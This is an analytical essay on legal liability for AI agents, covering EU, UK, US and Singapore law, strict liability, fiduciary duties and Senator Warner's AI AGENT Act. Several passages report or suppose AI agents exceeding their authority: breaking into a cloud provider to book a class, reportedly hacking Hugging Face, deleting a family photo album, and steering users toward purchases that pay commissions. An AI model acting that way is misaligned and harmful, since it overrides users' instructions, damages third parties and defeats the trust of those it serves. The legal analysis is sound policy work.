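A customer usually knows which company offered a service but not which companies supplied its parts. Several courts and regulators have therefore looked first to the company the customer dealt with. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

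Air Canada blamed the chatbot as a separate legal entity and pointed out that the correct policy was on its website. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page of the site over another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Moffatt won without having to explain how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it was.

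The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) similarly tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. It advises them to test the agent, have people check its work regularly, and correct problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the people affected.

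Most of the examples in this guidance concern agents that work for a business, such as one that handles refunds. A consumer's own agent is a harder case because it deals with outsiders on the consumer's behalf. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) discusses a hypothetical service that switches a customer's energy or insurance provider and makes purchases within limits the customer has set. The suggested safeguards include "liability if agent acts outside customer instructions". This would help someone like the cheesecake buyer, but the CMA offers it as an illustration, which does not create a right to compensation.

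ICO also argues against leaving the job to users, because members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to set up and maintain rules for an agent, or to deal with problems when it works too fast or on tasks too complex for them to follow. Suppliers should therefore have good controls in place before they sell an agent, and should make sure it suits the customer. ICO's *Tech futures* adds that organisations remain responsible for complying with data protection law when they develop, deploy or integrate agents.

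DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a joint paper by these two authorities and the UK's financial and communications regulators, also concludes that autonomy does not reduce an organisation's legal responsibility. The paper is not a statement of policy. According to the CMA, the four regulators followed it on 30 October 2026 with a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The ICO also plans dedicated guidance on agents for 2026/27 (ICO, 2026).

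Singapore launched a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before they use it, decide which people are accountable for it, and install technical controls. It also recommends that they give end users the information and training they need to use the agent responsibly.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

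The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, but the term excludes people using one for personal, non-professional purposes. Y would therefore be a provider, and Alice would be neither a provider nor a deployer.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to tell companies that build on those models what the models can and cannot do. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

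The Act's more demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate and secure. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its activity records for at least six months. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that are covered by their own safety rules.

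An agent that books classes or buys groceries would usually fall outside the high-risk category. Even if it were high-risk, a consumer product might have no deployer to carry out the human oversight that the Act calls for in a workplace. The Act also relies on regulators and fines and gives victims no separate claim for compensation. It may help someone like Alice mainly indirectly, because Y would find it harder to claim ignorance of a weakness that the developer had disclosed to it.

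### The defence that the AI acted on its own

A California statute, AB 316, bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, as Air Canada tried to do. If Z sued Y there, neither Y nor the developer could defend itself by arguing that the agent had decided on the break-in by itself.

The statute removes a defence but does not make anyone automatically liable. Z would still have to prove that Y owed it a duty, acted carelessly and thereby caused the loss. Y could still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, including Alice. Y might argue that it had tested the agent carefully for months and seen no such behaviour. That argument resembles the defence the statute removes, since both depend on the agent's unpredictability, but Y would now have to discuss its own precautions.

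### Operators who cannot inspect the model

A small company that rents a model can test it, restrict its tools or choose another, but it cannot examine the training data or correct the model's tendencies. Interface notes that companies further down the supply chain often carry an unfair share of the legal burden because they have little bargaining power over contracts. The CMA's approach still makes such a company answer to its customers. This gives customers one obvious company to complain to, but unless that company can recover money from the developer for faults in the model, it departs from the principle that responsibility follows control.

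Better disclosure would make the arrangement fairer. If a developer warned that its model sometimes bypasses a login when it cannot find a password, Y could block that behaviour or decide not to offer the agent. Y would then have real control over the risk and could reasonably be held responsible if it ignored the warning.

Hilbert proposes a rebuttable presumption to deal with hidden faults. If an AI system caused a foreseeable kind of harm, the court would presume that the system was defective unless the company showed that it had taken adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The rule would help Z, which has no access to the model. But if it applied only to Y, Y would have the same trouble as Z in finding out how the developer had trained the model. The presumption makes more sense against the developer, or against both companies together.

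### Agents with no operator

Some people install an agent on their own computer and connect it to a model of their choice. According to IMDA's paper, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is designed to do many tasks without further setup and has broad access to the user's device by default. Volunteers may have written parts of such an agent, and there may be no company running it for the user. The person who installs it chooses its permissions and tools, and so takes on much of the operator's role.

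This seems fair for a programmer who understands those choices. Hilbert suggests that, with adequate warnings, responsibility for open-source models could move from the developer to those who deploy and use them, so that people aren't discouraged from sharing their work. But someone who copies the installation commands from an online video has the control of an operator and lacks the knowledge. They could avoid the danger by not installing the agent, but may not know it exists.

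The people who published the agent did control how much access it had by default. A narrow default would protect inexperienced users, and experts could still widen it. But a claim against unpaid contributors might recover very little, and the fear of one could lead them to stop publishing. The EU's AI Act reflects a similar concern by exempting developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless the models pose systemic risks.

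### Harm that no single party controlled

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several subordinate agents, which copy large amounts of protected material from other people's websites. The agents cannot be defendants, and the user and the developer each have an excuse. The user's request was lawful and general, and the developer can argue that its product has many legitimate uses.

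Mukherjee and Chang propose using the system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. A court would examine what goal the system was pursuing, what consequences it could predict, and what safeguards it had. It would then trace how the actions of the people, companies and agents led to the harm. This could work well for the market report, because some company decided to let the agent create other agents and could have limited what those agents did.

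This view is harder to apply when the agents belong to strangers. DRCF warns that a network of agents can cause harm even if each agent appears harmless. Suppose thousands of people ask their agents to find an earlier appointment at a clinic, and the agents check its website every few seconds until it fails and patients cannot book at all. Each operator could have made its own agent check less often, but no operator alone could have kept the website running, and perhaps none knew what the others were doing.

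Hilbert points to the American law on cleaning up polluted sites as a model for harms with many contributors. Under that law, each party is liable for its share and has to produce the evidence if it disputes that share. In the clinic's case, the victims would not have to work out how much damage each agent did. They would still have to identify the operators, and could do so only if the agents had disclosed who operated them or the clinic had kept records that could distinguish the agents from ordinary visitors.

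## The view that companies should pay without proof of fault

Supporters of strict liability would make a company pay for harm an agent causes even when everyone has taken reasonable care. The victim would still have to show that the agent caused the loss and, under most versions, that it was defective.

Much of the case for this view rests on how little victims can find out about who was at fault. The people whose details leaked from Z, the cloud provider in the Alice case, do not know how the developer trained the model or what tests Y ran before it offered the agent. Some members of IMDA's group saw strict liability as a way to spare users and outsiders such disputes and leave the companies to argue among themselves. This matters most when the loss is small. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian case much like Alice's, in which a user asked an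 agent to get into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. That person may have lost only the price of the class, far less than an expert witness would cost.

Companies can also spread a loss in a way that victims cannot. Suppose an agent has a million users and its mistakes cost 10,000 of them $200 each in a year. The company could compensate all 10,000 by charging every user $2 more that year. The higher price would work like insurance. Customers could also learn something about the product from its price, because an agent that made twice as many mistakes would cost more to run.

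The remaining argument is that companies should pay because they profit from what makes agents unpredictable, which is their ability to find their own way to a goal. Some of the Singapore group thought that even a careful company should pay, since it released the agent knowing it was unpredictable. Users benefit from this ability too, and under strict liability they would still contribute, in small and predictable amounts, through the price of the agent.

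### Who pays first, and how much

Strict liability leaves open which company pays. Under one version the Singapore group discussed, the developer, the operator and any business deploying the agent would share liability from the start. Z could claim its whole loss from either Y or the developer. The two companies would then divide the cost in separate proceedings, partly according to how much control each had. The group expected these proceedings to be slow, because they would involve the same technical evidence that makes negligence claims difficult.

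The law could instead name one company to pay first and let it recover money from the others later. Y is the obvious candidate if the law chooses the company closest to the user, but the developer may be better if the law chooses by ability to pay. If Y were a start-up with little money, naming it could bankrupt it and still leave the victims without full compensation. Naming the developer would avoid this, but the developer would have to pay first for any harm caused by mistakes in Y's design.

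Other versions cap total liability. If Z lost $500,000 and thieves took $1,000 from each of 2,000 people (hypothetical figures), a cap of $1 million per incident would let each victim recover 40% of their losses, provided the money was shared in proportion to those losses. The group also considered limiting liability by the number of "hops" between the agent and the victim. A one-hop limit might cover Z, whose servers the agent attacked, but exclude the people whose documents Z stored, although they were the least able to protect themselves.

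A rule limited to agents that businesses offer to consumers would probably cover Alice's agent, but one limited to high-risk uses might not, because booking a class doesn't look risky beforehand, even if the agent later breaks into a server. Rules that sort agents by use generally have this problem, because the danger may come from a step that nobody listed as a use.

### The cheapest way to prevent an error

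Economists often ask who could prevent a loss most cheaply, and would make that party pay for it so that it has a reason to prevent it. In a hypothetical example, a user gives an agent 100 tasks a year, the agent makes a harmful error once in 10,000 tasks, and each error costs $200. The user can expect 0.01 errors a year, so the expected loss is $2 a year.

The company could add a safeguard that costs 50 cents per user per year and halves the number of errors, or the user could spend 30 seconds checking each task, which adds up to 50 minutes a year. In the table, the user's time is worth $15 an hour, and checking is generously assumed to catch every error.

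| Precaution | Yearly cost per user | Expected loss prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safeguard | $0.50 | $1.00 | Gain of $0.50 |
| User checks every task | $12.50 | $2.00 | Loss of $10.50 |

Checking would be worthwhile only for someone who valued their time at less than $2.40 an hour. The company has little financial reason to add the safeguard if the user bears the loss, unless customers can see that it makes the agent better. If the company bears the loss, spending 50 cents on the safeguard saves it $1.

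In theory, negligence law could produce the same result, because a court could find a company careless for leaving out a safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. But the court would have to know that the safeguard existed and how well it worked. Under strict liability, the company has a reason to look for the safeguard without waiting for a court.

That incentive depends on victims making claims. If only half did, the company would expect to pay $1 per user, and the safeguard would save it 50 cents, exactly what the safeguard costs. Companies could therefore underinvest in safety even under strict liability if small losses were too much trouble to claim.

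Users can prevent some errors more cheaply than companies can. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a $1,000 non-refundable holiday for the first week of the school break, and agents get the dates wrong in one such booking out of 200. The expected loss is $5 per booking. The company's software cannot detect the error, because both weeks are plausible, and having an employee phone the customer might cost $4. The customer can check the dates on a confirmation screen in 30 seconds, which is about 13 cents' worth of time. If the company always had to pay, the customer would have less reason to check. Lawmakers can avoid this by reducing compensation for users who carelessly approve the wrong dates, provided that the company displayed them clearly.

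### Strict liability in the European Union

The EU has adopted a form of strict liability that covers AI agents. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985. It defines software as a product, whether the software runs on the user's device or on a company's servers. According to the European Parliament's summary, the new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

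The date could matter for OpenAI's Dots, which were already available in the European Economic Area a week earlier, because the older directive still governs products that were on the market before the deadline. However, a software update can turn an existing product into a new one if it changes what the product does in a way the company's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. An update that let an agent move money for the first time might qualify.

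A claimant has to prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts judge this by what the general public can expect, taking into account how the company presents the product, its foreseeable uses, and the needs of its intended users. These factors should help users of an agent that a company advertises as needing no technical experience.

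According to the directive's introduction, a company cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product", so a general warning that agents make mistakes would not be enough. A manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should also remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. But the directive does not require compensation for every error. A court would still have to decide how safe people can expect an agent to be, and nobody yet knows whether one serious error in 10,000 tasks would make it defective.

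Liability begins with the manufacturer, which includes a company that sells another company's product under its own name. Y would be the manufacturer of Alice's agent. The developer could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, if a fault in the model made the agent defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The EU has chosen the version with shared liability and later contribution, in which the victim can recover the full amount from any liable company, and that company can then pursue the others.

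The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who publish an agent would therefore be exempt, but a company that built their code into a product it sold would be liable for defects in that code.

#### Evidence and presumptions

The directive's rules on evidence address the problem of the opaque chain. Once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use (the directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes).

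A further presumption covers cases that are too complex for the claimant to prove even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it likely caused the damage, and does not have to explain how the AI system works internally. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

#### Updates, defences and contract terms

Makers of ordinary goods can usually avoid liability for a defect that appeared after the product left their control. This defence is much narrower for software, because a company that can still update an agent still controls it. The company remains liable for defects caused by its updates, the system's continued learning, or a failure to supply updates needed for safety. A user who carelessly fails to install an update may receive less compensation.

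Someone else's wrongdoing does not reduce the company's liability if the product was defective. If an agent was less safe against prompt injection than the public could expect, the company could not pay less compensation because the attacker was also at fault.

Companies can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product. This defence could matter for AI, because a company might argue that no test could have revealed that its agent would break into a cloud provider. A court could reply that agents are well known to exceed their instructions sometimes, so that tendency was discoverable even if this particular break-in was not. Member states can remove the defence for specific types of product.

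The directive prohibits both contracts and national laws from limiting companies' liability to victims. OpenAI and Anthropic have clauses that make users responsible for an agent's actions, but these clauses could not defeat a valid claim under the directive.

### Deleted photographs and a wrong ticket

The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes.

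Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicate photographs and it deletes the whole family album. The photographs are private data, and deleting all of them looks like an obvious malfunction, so the user would have a good claim. The company would have to pay for recovering the files, but if a free backup exists, the user may have suffered no financial loss. If the photographs cannot be recovered, the main loss may be their sentimental value, which the directive covers only where national law does. A wedding photographer who kept client pictures in the same album could not claim for those pictures, because the directive excludes data that people use for work, even if they also use it privately.

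Suppose the agent buys a €300 ticket for the wrong Friday. The user has lost money, but the agent has not injured anyone, damaged property or destroyed data. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and the directive does not compensate it, even if the agent is plainly defective. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) interprets the directive the same way and contrasts its rules with a warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase in October that customers who give agents their login details will bear the resulting losses. The user would have to rely on contract law, consumer law or the rules on card payments.

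The victims in the Alice case would do little better under the directive, the EU's main strict liability law for AI, than under negligence law. Z cannot claim because the directive compensates only human beings. The other victims are people, but the agent exposed their documents without destroying them, and the directive leaves data leaks to privacy law. The money they lost to identity thieves is probably excluded too, as pure economic loss. Anyone who developed a medically recognised psychological condition might have a claim.

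This gap is part of a political dispute. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. The comparison suits a break-in better than a misread date, since people agree on what a charger should do. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, but the Act gives victims no claim of their own. Restoring the withdrawn proposal would not create strict liability either, because it was meant to make fault easier to prove.

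OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. Altman raised it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Such a framework might cover Alice's agent, but it would not help someone with an unwanted ticket.

### The position in the United States

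American courts could apply strict liability to AI agents in two main ways. They could treat running an agent as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, or treat the agent as a defective product.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in how a company tested, released, monitored or protected its system. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better precautions, as it has in computer security.

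Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, is more optimistic that fault can be proved. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact, without examining the car's data. A court that reasoned this way about Alice's agent could infer fault from the break-in, and the result would be close to strict liability. The inference is weaker for errors that a careful person could also make, such as booking the wrong Friday. Lior thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with companies that host or deploy the models bearing a share.

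American courts apply strict product liability most readily to manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle, where an item differs from its intended design. For a defective design, claimants in many states must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which brings the claim closer to negligence. Herbosch proposes classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would bring some AI errors under strict liability. Deciding what counts as inadequate would be difficult because, as IMDA's group noted, nobody can say definitively how many examples a model needs, or how varied they must be, before it is properly trained. American product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses, so the buyer of the wrong ticket would face much the same obstacle as in Europe.

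Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers, but Congress has not passed it. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has sued several AI providers, told Axios that existing consumer protection and product liability law can serve much of the same purpose in the meantime.

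### What happened when British banks had to pay

Opponents of strict liability predict that it would make users careless, remove the reward for careful companies, and expose companies to unlimited claims. Britain has tested similar predictions on its payment firms. Since October 2024, these firms have had to reimburse most consumers tricked by fraudsters into making a bank transfer within the UK. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim, and the victim does not have to show that either did anything wrong. The firms may deduct up to £100, and they may refuse customers who did not take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable.

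*Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, examined the first year of the UK's reimbursement rules for authorised push payment (APP) scams. The monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. Firms reimbursed 65% of all APP scam losses, up from 54%. The unreimbursed losses include payments the rules don't cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. For eligible claims alone, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms had returned £316 million, or 88% of the money, by the end of March 2026. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days, far faster than a lawsuit.

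#### Did customers become careless?

Frontier found no evidence that they did. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care, and confirmed cases of customers inventing a scam were even rarer.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew that the policy existed, so most could not have become less careful because of it. Some payment firms also told Frontier that they found the exception for careless customers hard to apply, so the low rejection rate may understate how many customers were careless. An AI company that had to refund unwanted purchases would probably advertise this, and its users might then take less care. On the other hand, losing money to a fraudster is distressing even for people who get it back. Many users would also want to avoid the trouble of a wrong ticket, which gives them some reason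 to be careful whatever the refund policy.

#### Did careful firms lose their reward?

Some members of the Singapore group feared that strict liability would treat companies that invest in safety the same as those that do not. It would in a lawsuit over a single accident, but a safer company would have fewer claims to pay over time.

The British figures support this reply. The five firms with the highest rates of scam money received, relative to their total payments, cut those rates by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no improvement. The worst firms had the most to save, and firms told Frontier that the policy had motivated or sped up many of their new controls. Part of the pattern could be regression to the mean, since firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to have more typical figures in the next.

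The evaluation could not compare firms under the rule with similar firms outside it, because the rule covered the whole market at once. Frontier therefore attributes the fall in fraud to the policy "at least partially". In its announcement, the Payment Systems Regulator attributes the whole £73 million to the policy, a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

#### Did the costs get out of hand?

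Total reimbursement stayed about the same in the first year, because firms refunded a larger share of a smaller amount of fraud. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and similar work, less than the £73 million fall in the value of scams. For most firms in the sample, annual reimbursement costs either fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, although one firm's rose by 2.6%. The regulator reports that no firm left the market. The £85,000 cap limited firms' exposure while fully covering more than 99% of eligible claims, which suggests that a cap on agent claims could also leave most consumers fully protected.

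Some of the fraud may have moved to payments sent abroad, which the rule does not cover. Losses from scams involving these payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the policy caused the whole increase, the net fall in losses would be only about £34 million, which is less than the firms' extra costs. Frontier could not determine how much of the increase came from the policy. It also gives a higher estimate of the fall in domestic scams, £91 million a year, which allows for cases that victims had not yet reported.

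Agent companies could shift risk in a similar way. If they had to compensate users for deleted files but not for bad purchases, they might have their engineers focus on preventing deletions and neglect the purchases.

The comparison works best for a user's own financial losses, which, like scam losses, are frequent, fairly small and easy to measure. It provides little guidance on break-ins, because an agent that attacks a server can harm thousands of strangers, while a bank transfer can cost the victim no more than the amount sent.

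### Insurance for cars and for agents

In Britain, Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, including for harm to strangers. With limited exceptions, the insurer cannot exclude this liability in its policy. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the victim has to prove only that the vehicle was at fault. The insurer can then pursue the manufacturer or a software developer.

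The Act's treatment of careless users could also suit agents. Browne Jacobson's *Insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* explains that people who let the car drive itself when it was plainly inappropriate can lose compensation for their own injuries if their negligence was the sole cause of the accident. The insurer must still pay everyone else. If Alice had been reckless, a similar rule for agents could reduce her compensation without reducing Z's.

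These provisions have been in force since April 2021, but there has been little chance to see how they work. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Britain opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May 2026 and that it was still unused in September. The Act therefore shows how lawmakers could require insurers to pay victims first, but not whether insurers could afford to do so or would recover much from manufacturers.

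The system also depends on drivers being required to buy insurance, and there is no such general requirement for AI agents. Some insurers may prefer to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. This lends some support to the objection about open-ended liability, since insurers specialize in pricing risk. But the exclusions also apply to negligence claims, and they allow insurers to sell separate cover for AI once they have enough data to set a price.

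When the European Commission evaluates the EU's new product liability rules, it must report on whether companies can obtain insurance. Until such insurance is common, victims may depend on the company's own money. If Y's policy excluded AI, Z and its customers might receive very little even if a court held Y strictly liable for everything they lost.

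## The view that an agent owes its user loyalty

Compensation helps only people who know they have lost something, and the buyer of an overpriced kettle may never find out that the seller paid the operator a fee. The law already deals with a similar problem in the case of lawyers and trustees. They act for people who cannot easily check their work, so they owe those people loyalty as well as care. Someone with these duties is called a fiduciary.

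Care is about competence, while loyalty is about whose interests the work serves. If an agent books a hotel for the wrong date by mistake, nobody gains, and the legal question is whether the companies behind it took reasonable precautions. If an agent books a more expensive hotel because the hotel pays the operator a commission, the operator has been disloyal even if the dates are right. Better testing would reduce the number of wrong dates, but it would not stop bookings made for the commission, because the agent may be working exactly as the operator wants.

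A fiduciary can also breach the duty of loyalty without causing any loss. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture that also profits the trustee. This is a breach even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a decision made without that conflict of interest. A negligence claim, by contrast, would fail without a loss.

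### Whom a shopping agent works for

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that both developers and operators should owe users a duty of loyalty. Its main example is Amazon, which in April 2025 introduced Buy for Me, an agent that buys products from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made the agent part of Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon benefits from keeping shoppers in its app and collecting data on what they buy from competitors, and it could steer shoppers towards its advertisers. According to the brief, Amazon does not tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives.

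This establishes a motive and an opportunity, but the brief reports no test in which an agent chose a worse product because of a payment. Its example of a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel is hypothetical. This evidence doesn't show how common steering is. The lack of documented cases is not very reassuring, since users rarely see the options an agent rejected.

That is also why Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure is not enough. A notice about commissions helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike what they read. They propose that companies should:

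- disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent
- not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services

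The last of these would catch some honest mistakes too, because a user might notice a wrong amount before approving a transfer.

Courts are unlikely to impose such a duty on their own, because agency law requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions, and users have no such control over developers and operators. The brief therefore asks Congress to pass a law modeled on the 1974 US law on employee benefit plans, which makes people fiduciaries only to the extent that they perform certain functions. The duty would apply only within the task the user had delegated, and it would begin in sectors that are already regulated, such as healthcare and finance. It probably wouldn't cover online shopping and hotel bookings at first, although the brief's clearest examples of conflict come from those areas.

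### When a company becomes a fiduciary

Lange gives a philosophical argument for the duty. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as they should, often focuses on the relationship between the user and the AI. Lange adds the developer as a third party because it decides how the system is trained, what it remembers and when it changes. "Developer" here means whoever has this control, so if the company that builds the system shares control with an operator, they also share the duties.

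Three features of the relationship help make the company a fiduciary: it has discretion over interests central to the user's welfare, the user cannot adequately protect those interests alone, and the user comes to rely on the company over time. These are not quite sufficient, since employers have discretion over their employees' central interests without being fiduciaries. The company must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest. Lange argues that it can do this through design, by building an assistant that presents itself as attentive to the user and invites reliance. Contract terms that deny any such undertaking do not necessarily cancel it.

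A general-purpose assistant meets this test if someone uses it for months, gives it custom instructions and trusts it with personal information. Muse and Dots could well qualify for regular users, but someone who tries an agent once to buy a kettle has a weaker claim to loyalty. Lange leaves open what happens when people run a downloadable model on their own computers or use an assistant because an employer requires it. The theory therefore gives little help to an inexperienced person who installs OpenClaw by following a video, or to employees who find that their company's software now includes an agent.

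Fiduciaries may still make a profit. Lange's rule is that a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that it does not affect the company's judgment, and if that fails, it must stop the activity. Meta's planned fee on Muse sales creates a conflict, which Meta could eliminate by charging users a subscription instead. To neutralise it, Meta could separate the staff who earn the fees from those who design how Muse chooses products, and let outsiders review the results. Charging every seller the same percentage would only partly solve the problem, because Meta would still earn more when people bought more expensive things.

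Lange also derives a duty of good faith, which limits changes that a company makes for the user's own good. Suppose a company decides that its users are careless and makes its agent ask for approval twice as often. Even if the company is right, Lange would expect it to justify the change and, where possible, let users choose a different setting. Changes required by law or needed to protect other people are exempt.

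The legal scholars Khan and Pozen object to earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries. In Lange's summary, they argue that conflicts of interest are built into the platforms' business, that the duty would be hard to enforce at scale, and that the fiduciary label could displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the theory to long-term relationships and treating it as a complement to regulation. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that in healthcare and finance, duties to patients and clients already coexist with, and sometimes override, duties to shareholders. But a doctor's income is usually easier to separate from the treatment than a shopping agent's fees are from its recommendations.

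### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed putting a duty of loyalty into American law. He released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), as S. 5051 on 21 July. It is pending before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Much of the bill concerns competition. It would make large online platforms give outside agents access on fair terms, so that an Amazon customer could shop there with another company's agent. The other main part is meant to stop assistants from serving the platform at the user's expense. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) calls such assistants "double agents".

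The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) sets out the definitions and duties in detail. The bill as introduced has the same main duties, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The draft applies to a "custodial user agent", software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. An agent that only tidies files on someone's computer would not be covered. People who run an agent for themselves count as its provider, so a hobbyist with OpenClaw would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, before the agent could use a platform's new interface.

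The table lists the agent's duties, with a hypothetical breach of each.

| Duty | Possible breach |
|---|---|
| Do not benefit at the user's expense | Booking a dearer hotel for a commission |
| Do not cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm | Spending the money in an account that is about to pay the rent |
| Follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations | Booking the wrong date |
| Act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person | Paying again after an error message without checking the first payment |
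| Safeguard the user's data | Sending a passport number to a stranger |
| Use data only for the delegated service | Using travel plans to target advertising |
| Keep real-time records of actions and show them to the user on request | Leaving a cancelled booking out of the record |
| Pass authority to another company's agent only with specific permission | Letting a hotel's agent use the user's card |

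Users could not waive these duties by contract or by any form of consent, and a company could not use its terms of service to lower what users may reasonably expect. OpenAI's clause making users responsible for an agent's actions would therefore leave the duties intact, although it might still affect who bears a particular loss.

The draft is less clear about the companies that provide agents. It places the duties on the agent, which cannot pay a fine. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and the FTC can hold it responsible for "a pattern or practice of violations", but a single overpriced hotel booking would probably not meet that standard. The ban on self-dealing also refers to benefits for the agent, although the provider receives the commission. Courts might well read the ban to include the provider, but Congress could easily make this explicit.

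The FTC could remove a provider from its register, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. A provider certified by an independent body would be presumed to have complied, but the FTC could rebut this. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the introduced bill does not allocate losses between users, sellers, platforms and providers. If someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive room than they expected, the bill does not settle who pays. The draft creates a working group on fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake", but only to prevent harm to businesses and the government, not to consumers.

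#### Records and standards

The required records would show what an agent did, which could also help in a payment dispute, but they would be less useful for proving disloyalty. A record of a $300 hotel booking would not have to include a better room that the agent found for $220. To show that the agent had passed over the cheaper room, the record would have to list the options the agent considered and any commission on each.

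The draft gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, 180 days after enactment to identify or develop technical standards for agents. These would cover permissions with defined limits that a user can revoke immediately, ways to verify an agent's identity and registration, and auditable records. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that an agent often uses its user's login, so a website cannot distinguish it from the user. With a verifiable permission, a hotel's website could refuse a $900 booking from an agent authorised to spend $300.

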